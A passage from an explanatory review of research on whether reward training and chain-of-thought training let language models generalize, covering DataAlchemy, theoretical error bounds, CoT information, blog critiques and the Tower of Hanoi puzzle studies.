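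When the usual strategy no longer worked, reward training rarely led the model to a new one, and accuracy often remained at 0%. On problems about the rank of a matrix, reward training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar kind but lowered it by 30 points, from 70%, on the unusual kind. Sun and colleagues report no supervised comparison, so these limits may not be specific to rewards. The experiments also used models from 2024 and little training data.

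### When does a model already have a skill?

Most of these results fit the proposed condition that reward training extends skills learned in pretraining and rarely creates missing ones. However, it is hard to tell which skills a model already has without first seeing whether reward training works.

Ni and colleagues measure the share of similar problems in pretraining, but their models failed on short strings that were common in pretraining and improved on one-step problems that were absent from it. For existing language models, they instead use perplexity, which is lower when a model finds text more predictable. Qwen2.5-7B gained 31.2 points on the mathematics set with the lowest perplexity and 5.2 points on the clinical set with the highest. Only four datasets support this pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

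A more direct measure is how often the model earns a reward before reward training begins. This initial rate could explain why one-step problems improved and why Chu and colleagues' base model learned nothing. It also fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding that rewards did not help with a story setting almost absent from pretraining. But the measure applies only to the questions used for reward training, so it cannot predict whether the improvement will carry over to others, such as OMEGA's harder problems.

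Critics of reward training also point out that its advantage shrinks when both the original and the trained model get many attempts at each problem. They take this as evidence that rewards only make existing solutions more common. Yuan and colleagues reply that this holds only for tasks on which the original model already does well with many attempts. Comparing models over many attempts can also hide a large practical change. If attempts are independent, raising a model's accuracy on a single attempt from 1% to 90% increases its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts by only about eight percentage points.

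As a model learns, it can also start to solve problems that were too hard before. In the earlier example, a model with 10% success at each link solved only 0.01% of five-part problems. If rewards on two-part problems raised its success at each link to 90%, it would solve about 66% of five-part problems (0.9⁴), and GRPO would then have many correct attempts to reinforce. Like training on a model's own longer solutions, this approach requires problems that gradually get harder. It would not help with an arbitrary substitution table for new symbols, because practice on the old symbols does not make the right answer easier to guess.

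## Whether trace-trained models only reproduce their training data

Zhao and colleagues found in DataAlchemy that small models trained on letters failed on new pairs of operations. They argue much more broadly that chain-of-thought reasoning, including in large pretrained models, is "a sophisticated form of structured pattern matching" and not logical inference.

Their data-distribution hypothesis is that training on traces makes a model tend to write similar traces. The model can adapt them to questions with a similar structure, but its accuracy should fall as the questions move away from the training data. They illustrate this with an answer from Google's Gemini about whether the United States was founded in a leap year. Gemini stated the leap-year rule correctly and worked out that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that it was a normal year. One answer from a commercial model cannot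 show what caused this contradiction.

Zhao and colleagues slightly softened the wording of their claim between versions. In the 2025 preprint, they describe a mirage that "vanishes" outside the training distribution and say that the size of the shift limits how well chain-of-thought reasoning works. In the 2026 abstract, they still call the mirage "brittle" but no longer say that it vanishes, and they say that performance depends on the nature of the shift as well as its size. The full text keeps the conclusion about pattern matching.

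### What "reproducing" could mean

Even in DataAlchemy, the claim that models only reproduce their training data is false if taken literally. The default model has about 68,000 parameters, which hold about 2.2 million bits at 32 bits each. A table of answers for one pair of operations would need about 8.6 million bits, because there are 456,976 four-letter strings and each four-letter answer carries 18.8 bits of information (4 × log₂ 26). The model still answers familiar kinds of question perfectly, so it must have learned rules that apply to many strings.

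The claim could also mean, more loosely, that models reuse patterns from their training traces. That would still allow generalization, because "apply each operation in turn" is one of those patterns, and a model that had learned it would have solved the missing pair, F1 followed by F1. The disagreement is therefore about which patterns a model learns and how widely they apply.

Zhao and colleagues accept that models can succeed on new questions that are "structurally similar" to training examples. Testing this requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the results. Otherwise, any question a model answers correctly can be called similar afterwards. Some of their explanations come close to doing that. When joining training examples together improved accuracy on new string lengths, they said the wider range of text lengths made mild shifts look in-distribution. They also describe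 fine-tuning on new examples as expanding the model's in-distribution "bubble".

### A limit based on the distance between training and test data

Their main theorem, introduced earlier, does use an independent measure of distance, the total variation distance Δ:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*).

With 456,976 training examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the last term is less than 0.002 times the largest possible loss, *B*, so the result depends almost entirely on Δ.

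The theorem can be informative when the shift is small. Suppose a model is perfect on familiar questions, and we measure error as the share of wrong answers, so *B* is 1. If 5% of the test questions are of a new kind and the rest come from the training source, Δ is 0.05, and the theorem bounds the model's error on the test at about 10%. The true limit is 5%, because the factor of 2 is unnecessary for a loss that cannot be negative.

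When every test question uses a missing pair of operations, Δ is 1 and the ceiling is at least as high as the worst possible loss, even without the unnecessary factor. The inequality therefore holds whether the model answers every question correctly or none.

Even a tighter upper limit on the error could not prove that a model fails. Zhao and colleagues would need a lower limit, and Δ alone cannot provide one, because Δ is also 1 for problems that models mostly solve. It is 1 when a model trained on three-step Atom-Task problems is tested on nine-step problems, yet the model solved 79.3% of those. It is also 1 for the unseen compositions that Ramesh and colleagues' small models solved almost perfectly.

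The preprint stated the theorem more loosely, allowing Δ to be any of several distance measures and using an unspecified constant instead of 2*B*. One of the suggested measures, KL divergence, is infinite when the two sources have no questions in common, so it would not help with a missing pair either.

Besides the novelty score and the length curve described earlier, Zhao and colleagues define a score for format. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and find the training prompt closest to the test prompt:

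format score = highest cosine similarity between the test prompt and any training prompt.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues subtract the score from 1 and apply an unspecified non-decreasing function to get Δ, so a closer match never gives a larger Δ. They don't show that this value equals the total variation distance in their theorem, and in general it won't. For example, "APPL, F1, F1" and "APPL, F1, F2" differ by one token, so many embeddings would probably give them a high similarity score. But the total variation distance between a source containing only the first and a source containing only the second is the largest possible.

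The exponential-decay theorem relies on a fixed factor for each kind of novelty. Judging from the published accuracies, the factor for a new combination is about 0.0001 in the models trained from scratch, 0.085 in LLaMA3-8B and roughly 0.9 on three-step Atom-Task chains. If experimenters have to measure the factor again for every model and training set, the theorem predicts very little.

### A limit based on errors at single steps

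Liang and colleagues start from the individual steps instead of the whole question. Their bound, introduced earlier, is

final error ≤ (*Bk* / log 2) × (sum of the errors at the single steps),

where *k* is the number of tokens per step. The error at each step is the model's average loss per token when everything before that token is correct.

The usual loss, −log *p*, grows without limit as the probability *p* of the correct token approaches zero. Liang and colleagues therefore clip it, treating any probability below a chosen threshold as equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the largest possible loss is *B* = log 100, or about 4.6.

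If a nine-step chain has an average loss of 0.01 at every step, the step errors add up to 0.09. A model has roughly that loss per step when it gives each correct token a probability of 99%. The last column comes from an intermediate result in the proof, which limits the chance of at least one mistake to *k*/log 2 times the sum of the step errors.

| Tokens per step | Ceiling on final error | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed share of fully correct chains |
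|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 4.6 | 87% |
| 10 | 5.98 | 4.6 | None |

The bound gives a useful guarantee with one token per step, but with ten it is higher than the largest possible loss and so guarantees nothing. This is because the same average loss per token now applies to 90 tokens instead of nine, and an error in any one of them can make the chain wrong.

Atom-Task's steps are probably much longer than ten tokens, since each line restates strings and lists of operations. With nine steps of 50 tokens each, the average loss per token would have to be below about 0.0015 for the bound to guarantee that any chains were fully correct. A well-trained model might achieve this on such predictable text, but Liang and colleagues don't report the losses needed to confirm it.

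They also show that the sum of the step errors is not too pessimistic a limit on the final error. In their example, every mistake leaves a mark that makes all later outputs wrong. If the chance of a mistake at each step is 1%, the final answer is wrong in 8.6% of nine-step chains, close to the sum of 9%. A much lower limit would require the model to have some way to recover from mistakes.

### What the step-based limit assumes

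The proof assumes that the model always chooses the most probable token, but a similar argument works if the model samples tokens instead. If the correct token has probability *p*, the chance of picking a wrong one is 1 − *p*, which is never larger than the loss on that token, −log *p*. The sum of the losses therefore still limits the chance of a mistake.

The state must also contain everything the next step needs. Each state in the theory is a fixed-length window of text, and older tokens drop out as the model adds new ones. If a later step depends on a dropped token, the window no longer determines that step. Atom-Task's full traces avoid this by repeating the remaining operations and the current string.

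The bound also uses the model's true error at each step, which an experimenter can only estimate from a sample, so Liang and colleagues add terms for the uncertainty in those estimates. Because one model performs every step, they can pool the examples from all *T* steps, and the uncertainty in the total grows with √*T* instead of *T*. For nine steps, this is a factor of three instead of nine.

The bound still requires very large amounts of data. With nine steps, one token per step, the same clipping and 95% confidence, one of these terms alone exceeds the largest possible loss unless there are about 31,000 examples of every step, while Atom-Task's training sets contain at most 7,800 steps in total. Another term grows with the number of trainable parameters, which usually far exceeds the number of examples. The bound helps explain how errors accumulate, but it cannot guarantee the accuracies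 that Liang and colleagues observed.

Their theory also assumes that the examples of each step are independent, but in a three-step training chain, each step follows from the one before. It covers only supervised training, not reinforcement learning or methods that search through several possible solutions when answering. Many current reasoning models use one or both.

The most important assumption is that the steps themselves are familiar. If they are not, the extra term described earlier, disc_i, enters for every step. It compares training and test errors for the worst model under consideration. Liang and colleagues show that

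disc_i ≤ 2*B* × (total variation distance between the two versions of step *i*).

The distance that made Zhao and colleagues' ceiling uninformative also appears in this guarantee, measured at each step as disc_i. It can reach its maximum even in Atom-Task, where most steps of a nine-step problem begin with longer lists of operations than a model sees in three-step training. A large network could implement a rule that works perfectly on short lists and fails on long ones, and because disc_i has to account for that rule, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

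The fine-tuned Qwen3-4B did not learn such a rule, or at least not often. Its success on nine-step problems therefore depends on how it handles unfamiliar lists, which the theorem doesn't explain. The inductive scratchpads described earlier fit the assumption better, because they make a late step look like an early one.

### How much a trace reveals about the rule

A more direct approach is to ask whether the training traces can distinguish the intended rule from rules that would fail the test. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures this with relative CoT (chain-of-thought) information. The measure covers every candidate rule that gives wrong answers on more than a chosen share of the test questions. For each of these rules, *P* is the probability that it produces both the correct trace and the correct answer on a random training question. The relative CoT information,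 *I*, is the smallest value of −log *P* among these rules.

With *H* candidate rules, the number of training examples needed to rule out all the bad ones with probability 1 − δ is at most

(log *H* + log(1/δ)) / *I*.

This gives a much clearer result than Δ when applied to DataAlchemy. Suppose the two candidate rules are "apply each operation in turn" and "after F1, always shift". If the pair F1, F1 is missing from training, the second rule also produces every training trace and answer correctly. *P* is therefore 1 and *I* is 0, and adding more examples of the same three pairs cannot guarantee that the model learns the intended rule.

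Now suppose 0.015% of the training questions use the missing pair. The wrong rule fails on nearly all of these, so *I* rises to about 0.00015. At 95% confidence, about 24,600 examples are enough to choose between the two rules, and only about four of them would contain the missing pair. A real network can learn many other rules and may need more evidence, but the calculation helps explain why Zhao and colleagues' models recovered after so little fine-tuning.

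Altabaa and colleagues also describe a case in which traces support generalization to any length. A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If the trace shows each state, the learner can see individual transitions, and the same transitions apply to longer inputs. With random training inputs, *I* is at least

(number of symbols)^−(ℓ+1),

where, roughly speaking, ℓ is the number of symbols needed to reach any state. For two symbols and ℓ = 3, *I* is at least 1/16. There are 65,536 ways to define the transitions of a machine with four states and two symbols, so about 225 training examples would be enough to identify the right one with 95% confidence. The learner could then process inputs of any length.

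This guarantee depends on limiting the candidate rules to finite-state machines. A transformer can also learn rules that work up to the training length but fail beyond it. If we include those rules, *I* falls to zero for longer inputs, as it would for nine-step problems in Atom-Task. The formula no longer guarantees success, but it doesn't predict failure either, because training may favor the intended rule over the others that fit the data.

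Altabaa and colleagues also analyse a learner that chooses the rule with the shortest description among those that match all its training traces. Such a preference could explain why variety helps. A shortcut that fits three pairs of operations may be as simple as the intended rule, but one that fits dozens of varied compositions would probably need a long list of special cases. However, trained networks don't necessarily choose the shortest rule, and this result covers only tests from the training distribution.

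### Objections to the model and the task

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about the preprint, Goedecke argues that DataAlchemy reveals little about reasoning models because its models are too small and its task isn't reasoning. He puts the model at about 600,000 parameters, but the preprint's default model is even smaller. It has four layers and represents each token with 32 numbers, and a table in the preprint's later version lists a model of that shape as having 68,000 parameters.

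Goedecke doubts that the results would hold for models with 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues later tested models near the first two sizes, training models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuning models with 8 billion and 14 billion. The largest model trained from scratch is about 44,000 times the size of the default. The larger models did better on familiar questions and mild shifts but, like the default model, failed on the stronger shifts. Varying the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, from almost zero to 1 made little difference.

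These experiments make small model size an unlikely cause of the original failures. If three training pairs are compatible with two rules, adding parameters doesn't provide evidence for which one is correct. But the experiments don't show that large models fail after more varied training. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained only on letter puzzles, and the pretrained models were trained for 24,000 steps on one narrow format. Goedecke's argument is about the abilities of general reasoning models, and a high parameter count alone doesn't produce those abilities.

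His own claim that small models lack the capacity to reason is also uncertain. He bases it partly on the absence of reasoning models before September 2024, which could have had other causes. The maze models described earlier had only about 380 million parameters and learned to write valid search traces, but the traces became less reliable on longer searches.

His objection to the task is harder to answer. He distinguishes computation, which follows a fixed procedure, from reasoning, which requires a choice between possible approaches. Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" before changing approach. DataAlchemy's traces contain no alternatives, mistakes or corrections, so they give a model no examples of reconsidering a step.

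This limits what the experiments can show about search and self-correction. They are still relevant, because a model also has to carry out the steps it chooses, and a basic part of that is following new combinations of known instructions. Goedecke goes further and argues that reasoning requires human language. The maze traces are a counterexample to the strong form of this claim, since they use coordinates and costs to track alternative routes. He later clarified that he meant language models built to reason in natural language.

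A small change to DataAlchemy would make the model choose between approaches. The question could give the original string and the result, rather than the operations, and ask which two operations turn the first into the second. To get from APPL to PLAP, the model might try F1 then F2, get CCYN, reject it, and then try F2 twice. Each attempt would be easy to check, and the experimenter would still know all the training data. Tests on longer sequences could then show whether the ability to try alternatives extends beyond the training examples.

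Goedecke also criticizes Zhao and colleagues for not comparing their models with people. People rely on familiar templates, include irrelevant details and make mistakes outside their expertise, so these failures alone can't show whether a model is reasoning or only imitating reasoning. Researchers could easily run a human test by having participants study examples of the three training pairs, without explanations of F1 and F2, and then try the fourth. Many participants would probably assume that each symbol keeps its meaning, but that assumption would come from experience the small models don't have.

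The comparison with people matters more for the claim that the models don't really reason than for Zhao and colleagues' practical advice. They recommend testing models on shifted questions and having experts check the models' reasoning in fields such as medicine, finance and law. A fluent trace with a wrong conclusion can mislead a reader whether or not people make similar mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which language models often gave the same final answer after the experimenters falsified or removed steps in the trace. This suggests that a written trace doesn't always determine the answer. It doesn't show that the answer came from a memorized pattern, because the model may have worked it out internally or corrected the altered step.

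### Puzzles and games with unknown training data

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested much larger reasoning models on harder problems, using puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough, and past a certain difficulty the models wrote shorter traces as the puzzles became harder. Zhao and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can reason too long on easy problems and stop too early on hard ones.

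A sudden drop in accuracy can also have a simpler cause, which is that longer solutions give a model more chances to make a mistake. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for *n* disks has 2^*n* − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. If a model has an independent 0.1% chance of error on each move, it will solve about 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and almost no fifteen-disk puzzles, even though it is equally good at choosing the next move in each. This doesn't explain why the traces became shorter, though.

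In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen objected that some of the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could write. At ten tokens per move, a fifteen-disk solution would take about 330,000 tokens. A ten-disk solution would take only about 10,000, so the output limit cannot easily explain failures at that size. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that held three, were impossible. Because no sequence of crossings satisfies the rules, a model's failure on these puzzles is not evidence about its reasoning.

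Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to generate the Tower of Hanoi moves. The original failures may therefore reflect difficulty carrying out thousands of steps without a mistake, rather than not knowing the procedure. But programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and online, and the models may have memorized one. Outside researchers don't know what was in the models' training data, so neither the failures nor the successful programs can show how far the models had generalized.

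Tests on unfamiliar games have the same limitation. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. These games meet Goedecke's requirement much better than letter puzzles do, because a player has to test ideas and abandon those that fail. But a model may have trained on many games with similar rules, so even a high score would not show how far it had generalized. Researchers would need a record of its training data to check how new the games were to the model. They have that record for models trained from scratch, but so far those models have been tested on much simpler tasks.
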